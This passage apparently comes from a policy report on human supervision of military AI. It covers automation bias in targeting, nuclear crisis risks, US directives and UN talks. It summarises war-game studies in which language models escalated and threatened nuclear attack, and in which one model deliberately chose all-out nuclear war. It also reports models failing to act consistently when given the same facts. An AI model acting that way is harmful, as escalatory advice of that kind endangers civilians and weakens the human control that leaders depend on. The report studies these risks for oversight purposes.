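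Both sides could be describing the same software, because a database that ranks people works much like a recommendation system if officers treat its rankings as recommendations. The military's rules may also have required independent examinations that tired officers didn't perform. Outsiders cannot easily check either possibility, because Israel has not published the system's records and the six officers spoke anonymously. The officers' account resembles the reports about Minab in that a person formally approved the target but seldom had evidence that could have contradicted the machine.

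Better supervision of each target would not have changed every decision. The officers also said that commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, which the military disputes. An analyst who correctly confirms that someone is a militant is not reviewing that limit, which only people who supervise the whole campaign can question.

### What makes supervision better

The most obvious improvement is to give supervisors evidence from outside the system they are checking. CENTCOM has moved in this direction since Minab. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts get more public information about civilian activity nearby, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. CENTCOM has also strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still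 cannot correct the main database, and nobody has published evidence that the changes reduce errors. More alerts may not help much if, as CNN's sources say, officials ignored the old ones. It would probably be safer if the software blocked a target from being sent for approval until a named person had resolved the alert.

Some experimental evidence supports making people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), using AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. Some participants had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw the advice straight away with an explanation. But participants liked these designs least, so staff at a busy headquarters might soon switch them off.

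Explanations alone are a less promising remedy. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right. For example, a recommendation to attack a building looks more convincing when it lists four reasons, even if all four come from one outdated entry.

Supervisors can also practise on errors that their managers have planted. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find more rare targets afterwards. A targeting cell could likewise add known schools and clinics to its target lists and record how many its reviewers caught. It could then show a legislature a measured catch rate instead of a promise that people are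 in charge, which is close to what Green asks for. The cell would also need a reliable way to block attacks on the planted sites.

Medicine provides good evidence that supervision can work on a large scale. The Swedish MASAI trial divided more than 105,000 women having breast scans into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system first sorted the scans by risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other, and did 44 per cent less reading. False alarms hardly increased. The system succeeded partly because it moved human attention to the difficult cases. However, hospitals had years of scans with known outcomes to train and test it on, whereas armies rarely find out so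 reliably whether their targets were correct.

Supervisors also need to keep their skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent after the centres introduced it. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall. But the finding supports having reviewers regularly do some work without AI, especially if they are expected to take over when it fails.

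There is less direct evidence on supervisors' authority and freedom from punishment, although every other measure depends on them. The Pentagon's remaining civilian-harm staff have an AI assistant that cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 per cent in an army exercise, but faster assessments won't save anyone if staff are afraid to send them to commanders. Wes Bryant, the former head of such assessments at their office, told The Intercept that the staff are "supposed to shut up, keep their heads down". Bryant lost the job after objecting to the cuts and has reason to be critical, but a serving official agreed with the description.

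## AI advice in crises and nuclear command

Analysts could have checked the Minab school weeks before the attack, but a president who hears that nuclear missiles may be on their way has only minutes to decide how to respond, and nobody can undo a mistaken launch. No nuclear-armed state has said that it would let AI decide whether to launch. But AI could change what leaders believe, which options they see and how long they have to choose.

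### How a crisis could speed up

A missile fired from a silo in Russia takes roughly 30 minutes to reach the United States. Suppose the American military needs 8 minutes to detect the launch and judge whether it is real, and another 10 to send and carry out an order. That leaves the president 12 minutes to decide. If AI cut the first step to 3 minutes, the president would have 17, so faster warning can give leaders more time. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 12 minutes, which would leave the president no time to decide even with the faster warning.

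The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) predicts the opposite, that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for human judgement. Both could happen, because the technology that reads radar data faster also helps an enemy strike more targets in an hour, and generals who get information sooner may expect a decision sooner. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information. A president who received 40 alerts in those 12 minutes would have 18 seconds for each.

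Another danger is that two automated systems react to each other. Suppose one country puts its bombers on alert, its rival responds by moving missiles out of their bases, and the first country responds in turn. If each government needs four hours to notice and answer a move, six moves take a day, and diplomats have time to call each other. If software recommends each answer and officers approve it within five minutes, six moves take half an hour.

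Something like this happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010. According to regulators, a fund manager's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts, and sold faster when trading was heavier, regardless of the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly traded them back and forth, which raised trading volume and so made the first program sell faster. At one point the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market halted the slide, and prices soon recovered most of their losses. Economists still disagree about how much the first program contributed to the fall.

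The comparison has limits, because those programs were allowed to trade on their own, whereas nuclear-armed states keep people between a warning and a launch. Traders also profit from speed, while both sides in a nuclear crisis usually have reason to slow down. But the exchange could pause trading and cancel absurd trades afterwards, and no one has that power over two rival states. Each firm could also test only its own program, and a government likewise cannot test its AI with its rival's because the rival will not share it.

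### Fear for hidden forces

A leader can wait to respond if enough of the country's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Several states therefore hide some of their weapons in submarines or on trucks that move around. If a satellite photographs a truck every two hours, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 80 kilometres between photographs, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 20,000 square kilometres. With a photograph every ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. People could not study that many photographs in time, but AI might be able to.

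So far, hiding mobile launchers and submarines seems to work. Iran reportedly kept most of its mobile launchers despite the American bombing, and Russia and China have far more land to hide theirs in. Submarines are even harder to find, because light and radar barely penetrate seawater and a quiet submarine is hard to hear over the noise of the ocean.

However, a government can't be sure what its rival can find. Suppose it has 50 mobile launchers and believes its rival has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. It expects five to survive. If it comes to believe the figure is 99 per cent, it sees about a 60 per cent chance of losing all of them. In a crisis, it might launch early or let local commanders launch without further orders. Either choice makes an accidental war more likely, even if the rival's real abilities haven't changed.

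Attacks with conventional weapons could cause the same fear. The Arms Control Association warns that autonomous weapons might strike nuclear-related sites and provoke a nuclear response, and cites an Indian attack on such sites during the 2025 war with Pakistan. Mutual assured AI malfunction depends on sabotaging a rival's AI project, and that sabotage would carry a similar risk if it damaged networks that nuclear forces also used.

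### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how language models behave in crises by having them lead invented countries. Each game had eight countries and lasted 14 turns, and each of the five models played ten games in each of three scenarios. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model more cautious was the most violent.

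The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts. They also behaved much the same whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which is a serious flaw in a tool for predicting what people will do. The models in both studies are long out of date.

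In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced their intended action and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose choice it was knew this was an accident. In the table, the wins exclude games between two copies of the same model, but the last two columns include them.

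| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it threatened all-out nuclear attack or went further | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 29% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 was restrained when it had plenty of time, which its opponents exploited, but it escalated drastically when a deadline meant certain defeat. It never chose all-out war. Both of its all-out wars began when the accident rule raised a lesser choice to the maximum. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

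Threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minor concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them.

The largest test so far had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and the wording. They put each version to eight models five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

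The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). That gap may partly reflect real differences in policy, and Jensen and colleagues do not call it bias.

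Payne reports tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, compared with 2 per cent of answers. Repetition explains some of the difference. Games averaged about 31 decisions, so a 2 per cent chance at each decision would produce at least one nuclear strike in about 47 per cent of games. Payne also seems to count every step above a certain rung of the escalation ladder, including some that are only threats. The rest of the difference probably arises because each side faced an opponent that was also escalating.

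### From games to governments

These experiments can reveal faults that a buyer should know about. An AI adviser that recommends a nuclear threat one day and negotiations the next, given the same facts, is a poor basis for a decision. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed under a deadline, which suggests that a model can pass a test without time pressure and still behave dangerously when time is short. A defence ministry could run such tests on the system it plans to use.

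These war games show much less about what a government would do. Payne's games had to produce a winner, so a concession moved a player towards defeat, whereas real governments can settle a dispute on terms both can accept. Jensen and colleagues offered fixed options that left out consulting allies or asking for more information. They also had no human answers for comparison. Fear may restrain people in a way it doesn't restrain models, although human players in a war game aren't putting their families at risk either.

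A more useful experiment would give people advice from a language model and measure whether their decisions change, since nobody proposes letting a model decide in a president's place. Research on automation bias suggests that the advice might change their decisions.

### What Petrov added

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

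Petrov later explained that a real American attack would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it, and ground radar showed nothing. Apart from the radar, these reasons came from his knowledge of the world rather than from the satellite data.

His scepticism also made statistical sense. If a warning system produces a false alarm every five years and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years, there are 200 false alarms for every real one. During a severe crisis, the chance of attack might rise to once in ten years. That would leave only two false alarms for every real one, so operators would have reason to take the same signal far more seriously. September 1983 was a tense month, because Soviet forces had just shot down a South Korean airliner.

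However, one lucky case proves little. Petrov said afterwards that the odds had seemed about even to him, and another officer might have reported an attack. His superiors might then have doubted the report, so his decision may not have been all that prevented a war. And if the missiles had been real, the same judgement would have deprived the Soviet leadership of minutes it needed to respond.

In other false alarms, American computers displayed a Soviet attack in 1979 because of a training program and in 1980 because of a faulty chip. In 1995 Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile. People held back in all four cases, but even if they were wrong half the time, they would make four correct decisions in a row about once in 16 tries. The record may also be biased, because one wrong decision might have left no historians to compile it.

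The record is therefore weak evidence that people reliably catch false alarms, but better evidence of what helps them do so. Petrov had a second source, knew the system's weaknesses, and was willing to disappoint its designers. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his logbook properly, which gives other officers little encouragement to act as he did.

### How AI could steady a crisis

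Better software might have spared Petrov the decision. It could have checked the satellite signals against radar and the position of the sun, and marked them as doubtful within seconds. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

Suppose AI cut false alarms from one every five years to one every 50 years. In normal times there would still be 20 false alarms for every real attack, but officers who had never seen a false alarm might immediately believe the next one. Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train AI on, so they must use simulations, which may leave out details such as an odd reflection from a cloud. Fewer false alarms would still be worth having, provided officers practised on false alarms and kept a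 separate source of evidence.

AI could also help rivals to check on each other. In a crisis, software might reassure a government by quickly confirming from satellite images that the other side's bombers were still in their usual places. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions better verification of nuclear disarmament as an opportunity. But software able to count mobile launchers for a treaty could also help to target them.

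An AI adviser might suggest innocent explanations that a frightened staff had overlooked, but it may also identify a possibility and still give it the wrong weight. In one of Payne's games, Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might hide a real strike, predicted another threat anyway, and lost.

### Four tasks in nuclear command

Authorisation, the leader's decision to use the weapons, is only one part of nuclear command. Warning means detecting an attack and judging whether it is real. Planning means preparing the options, including targets and likely consequences. Communication carries reports up to the leader and orders down to the crews, who have to check that an order is genuine.

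Suppose a government promises only that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Software reports with 97 per cent confidence that an attack is under way. Another program lists three responses, all of them nuclear, and recommends the second. The president has six minutes to decide and picks that one. The government has kept its promise, although software supplied the evidence and the choices.

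Communication can fail without anyone making a bad decision. If an automated defence against hackers mistakenly cut off part of a military network during a crisis, a submarine might lose contact with its commanders. The crew or the rival might take this as the start of an attack. Hackers could also feed false data into the system. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, says many experts and former officers have raised this danger.

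It is hard for outsiders to tell how far AI has already entered these tasks. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on protecting nuclear command from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that integration is under way without adequate safeguards. Both can be true, because even slow integration can move faster than the work to make it safe.

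### What nuclear states have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The statement covers only the authorisation of nuclear use. Biden's national security adviser said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that it was the first time the two countries had made this statement.

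Britain and France go further, with a policy, quoted by the UN General Assembly, of keeping people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". "Informing" should cover much of warning and planning, and "executing" much of communication, but each government decides which actions are critical. According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), the Biden administration took a similar position for American weapons, so it held itself to a broader standard than the one it agreed with China.

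Russia has also said in some form that people will stay in control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having done so, all except Israel and North Korea. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if the leadership was dead.

A threat to retaliate can be hard to believe, because a leader whose country is already in ruins gains nothing by destroying another. The threat is more believable if a machine would carry it out anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which gives governments a motive to weaken human control. But with weaker human control, a false alarm could start a war that no one chose.

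In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command as a whole, including its communications. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted in favour and nine, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, voted against. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against, so China must have abstained. These votes don't show that the governments want automated launches. Britain and France opposed the resolution although their own policy on human control is nearly as broad, and nuclear powers generally dislike having other countries regulate their arsenals.

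Washington and Beijing have since made more promises but given little detail. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After they met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That sounds broader than the 2024 statement, but "involved" is weaker than "in control". Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

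None of these statements is a treaty, although the American defence bill has a clause on the subject. Rivals can't inspect each other's nuclear command software, so they have to take the promises largely on trust. The Arms Control Association proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways they could fail.

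The Arms Control Association also wants nuclear states to abandon plans for prompt retaliation. If a leader did not have to respond before the missiles landed, people would have hours to find out whether a warning was real. This would help whether the mistake came from AI, a faulty chip or a frightened officer. But a government will accept the change only if it trusts its hidden forces to survive an attack.

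## Rules that require human supervision

Governments have promised human control over nuclear weapons without agreeing on how to verify it. A workable rule must specify whom it applies to, what they must do, how others can verify that they did it, and what happens if they didn't. Many hospitals have such a rule for dangerous drugs. It applies to every nurse on the ward and requires a second nurse to calculate the dose independently before the first one gives it. Both sign a chart, which managers can compare with the pharmacy's records, and a nurse who skips the check may face discipline. If the rule required only that a second nurse be "involved", nurses could comply without checking the dose.

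Most rules on military AI leave at least one of these points open.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It binds the whole Pentagon and the armed forces, including the engineers who design weapons and the commanders who use them. It does not cover cyber operations, mines or systems that are not weapons. Maven recommends targets but does not fire weapons, so it seems to fall outside the directive. The directive's review process therefore probably did not affect the strike on the school in Minab.

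The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding whether, where and for how long to use the weapon. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request further input from an operator.

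The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to authorise an attack at some point, though even officials have said it does. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said in February 2021 that Pentagon policy required this. He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Five years later a Pentagon official made much the same claim about the directive in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The claim may still describe what American forces do in practice. Michael Horowitz, the automation-bias researcher, presented the 2023 version of the directive as a Pentagon official. He told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

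The directive relies on senior review instead. Three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They check that its design leaves room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before the armed forces can field the weapon, three officials, including two from the first review, must approve it again. At this stage, tests must have shown, for example, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The reviews must start again if there is a big change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings.

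Many weapons are exempt, and a small difference in use can decide the matter, as these examples show.

| Weapon | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|
| Drone that attacks a particular tank formation chosen by an operator | No |
| Drone that looks for any tank of a certain model | Yes |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while an officer can stop it | No |
| The same gun when nobody can stop it | Yes |
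| The same gun, with an officer watching, set to fire at people | Yes |

The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. If a weapon fails its review, the Pentagon may not develop or field it, but the directive sets no penalty for someone who skips the process, and the Pentagon judges its own compliance. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

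The vague wording is defensible because a crew with 27 seconds to stop a missile needs a different kind of supervision from a planner choosing a factory to bomb next week, and "appropriate" covers both. But the vagueness also makes it very hard for anyone outside the Pentagon to show that a particular level of judgement was too low.

### Trump's order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is mainly about adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

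The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition doesn't require anyone to approve an attack beforehand. An officer who watches a drone attack the wrong lorry and then switches it off has arguably met it. A human on the loop would satisfy the definition, and perhaps so would someone who reviews the results afterwards.

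The clearest penalties in the memorandum are for suppliers. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One policy is that no company may be able to switch off an AI system that the armed forces depend on, which the Pentagon had said it feared Anthropic might do. Commanders remain "responsible and accountable", but the memorandum adds no specific punishment for them, and nobody can use it to sue the government.

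Trump also cancelled Biden's 2024 rules on AI in national security and the accompanying guidance, which included the American promise to keep people involved in informing and executing nuclear decisions. The public part of Trump's memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the memorandum provides for a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise remains there.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected within a week. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops and on civilians in allied countries, which might then close their bases or airspace to American forces. He pointed out that this gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by tampering with a system that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry. He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated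 to preventing civilian harm, a fair question after the cuts to the civilian-harm teams.

Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, since they have to fight with them. That is a good reason to expect them to test carefully for breakdowns and friendly fire, but a weaker reason to expect them to take care not to hit a foreign school. Horowitz still thought Congress should require human judgement by law.

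The deadline fell on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public standard. In July Just Security argued that the directive needed tighter definitions more than an overhaul, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

The Pentagon is reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to choose a commander by 7 January and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. The new command needs authorisation from Congress, though according to the memo Hegseth can delegate his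 existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

The command would have to follow Directive 3000.09, like the rest of the Pentagon. It could improve supervision by bringing the people who test autonomous weapons together with those who train operators. But its official mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. If Hegseth judges its commander by the number of drones delivered, the commander would have little reason to welcome a slow review.

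### What Congress may put into law

The Pentagon wrote the directive itself and can easily change it, whereas a law would bind even a defence secretary who disliked it. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would put much of the directive into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had pressed for language of this kind. Neither phrase is precise, but the bill also lists features that could be built and tested. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, end an attack and take manual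 control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

The bill would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting, but the bill would not do so. Software could therefore still draw up the list of options that a president sees.

The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. NOTUS reports that the Pentagon would have to tell Congress about incidents. Near misses are worth recording because they are much more common than disasters. If a drone locks on to an ambulance 20 times for every time it fires on one, the record could reveal the fault before anyone dies.

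These rules depend heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to make sure the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If the office still finds a breach, the most likely consequences are political, such as a hearing or a refusal to fund the weapon.

None of this is law yet. The House and the Senate have to agree on a single text, and they could weaken or drop any of these clauses before it reaches Trump.

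### Three years of UN talks and one verb

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto.

A group of government experts (GGE) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might contain. The draft *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. It calls for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control, which is about as vague as the Pentagon's wording.

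The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed text a "monumental result", according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report includes a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on testing and accountability. Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few countries had deleted important paragraphs at the last minute. Human Rights Watch also called the report "significantly watered down" in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Turkey accepted the wording on human control on the understanding that it set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, according to another UN transcript. If other governments read it the same way, they have agreed on the wording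 more than on what an officer must do.

Supporters of a treaty wanted the November review conference to start formal negotiations based on this text. The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly called the conference "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 66 members of the convention, just over half, that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text.

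*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened over the week. By the early hours of Saturday 21 November, the protocol had become "an instrument", which might not be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three in the morning, the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the prohibitions. Løvold works with a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome he describes matches the one in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

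The main positions differ more than their shared wording suggests. The United States prefers voluntary standards. Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. China welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept. It has said for years that it would support banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its 2022 definition describes a weapon that, among other features, nobody can stop once it has started, so a drone with an off switch might not be banned.

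Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The coalition used a stricter test in August, so comparing the two counts doesn't show how much support grew. Campaigners also name India and Israel among the main opponents, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

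ICRC (2026) makes one of the more concrete proposals, which is to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and to limit the rest to objects that are military by nature. Tanks and missile batteries would qualify, but bridges would not, because a bridge becomes a military target only when an army is using it, and the ICRC wants people to make that sort of judgement. An inspector would also find it easier to check what a weapon's software has learned to recognise than whether its operator exercised enough judgement.

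No single country can block the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions aren't binding. In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly asked the CCW's members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiations". In the Assembly's disarmament committee, 156 countries voted for the resolution and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

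Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997. They could then agree on strict rules without Russia's consent, but those rules would not bind Russia. Countries can also leave such treaties. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. A treaty without the main military powers might still make some buyers and manufacturers more cautious, but it would do little about the weapons that worry its supporters most.

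### Summits and talks between Washington and Beijing

Governments also discuss military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration on human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing, Reuters reported. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their enemies do.

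American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, six months before Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons. The channel on AI safety that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could become a place to discuss military uses, and the two leaders' November understanding gives officials something to work on there. But the governments have published no definition of the "military decisions" in which people must be involved, so the term could cover both checking a spare-parts order and approving an air strike. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, an American and a Chinese researcher try to narrow this down by suggesting steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses.

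The international texts answer the four basic questions as follows.

| Text | Whom it binds | What people must do | Who tests compliance | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN experts' report, 2026 | Nobody yet | Exercise judgement and control to keep attacks lawful | Nobody | Nothing under the text itself |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nobody | Nothing specific, since it is about negotiations | Nobody | Nothing |
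| REAIM declaration, 2026 | 35 countries, politically | Remain responsible for AI-powered weapons | Each government | Perhaps criticism |
| Trump–Xi understanding, 2026 | Two governments, politically | Be involved in military decisions that use AI | Each government | Perhaps criticism |

The laws of war apply whether or not software is involved, so a commander who orders an indiscriminate attack can still face prosecution. But there is no duty to supervise the software before something goes wrong.

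### European rules for civilian AI

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring people for loans and some police work. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under Article 14, they should also be aware of automation bias.

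The law binds both the company that builds the system and the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys software to assess borrowers, the developer has to build in ways to control it, and the bank has to assign supervisors with the necessary training and authority. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. But for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

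Developers can usually assess their own compliance before selling a high-risk system, although some biometric systems need an outside assessor. The systems must keep automatic logs, and national authorities can demand documents and investigate. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, which is more than a proper check would cost.

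But a bank could meet every formal requirement and still have supervisors who miss most errors, because people who know about automation bias can still succumb to it. Ben Green's objection would apply unless regulators read "effectively" as requiring companies to measure how many planted mistakes their supervisors catch.

The Act, which contains the EU's most detailed rules on human supervision, also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European governments kept defence under national control, and the laws of war still govern targeting. But under the Act, an image-recognition program could need a trained supervisor when a police force uses it and not when an army uses it to look for targets, where mistakes are more often deadly.

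They also don't apply to civilian systems yet. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Supporters of the delay wanted to give companies time to prepare and regulators time to finish technical standards. But by late 2027, the agents that companies supervise may be very different from those the standards were written for.

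### How could an inspector tell?

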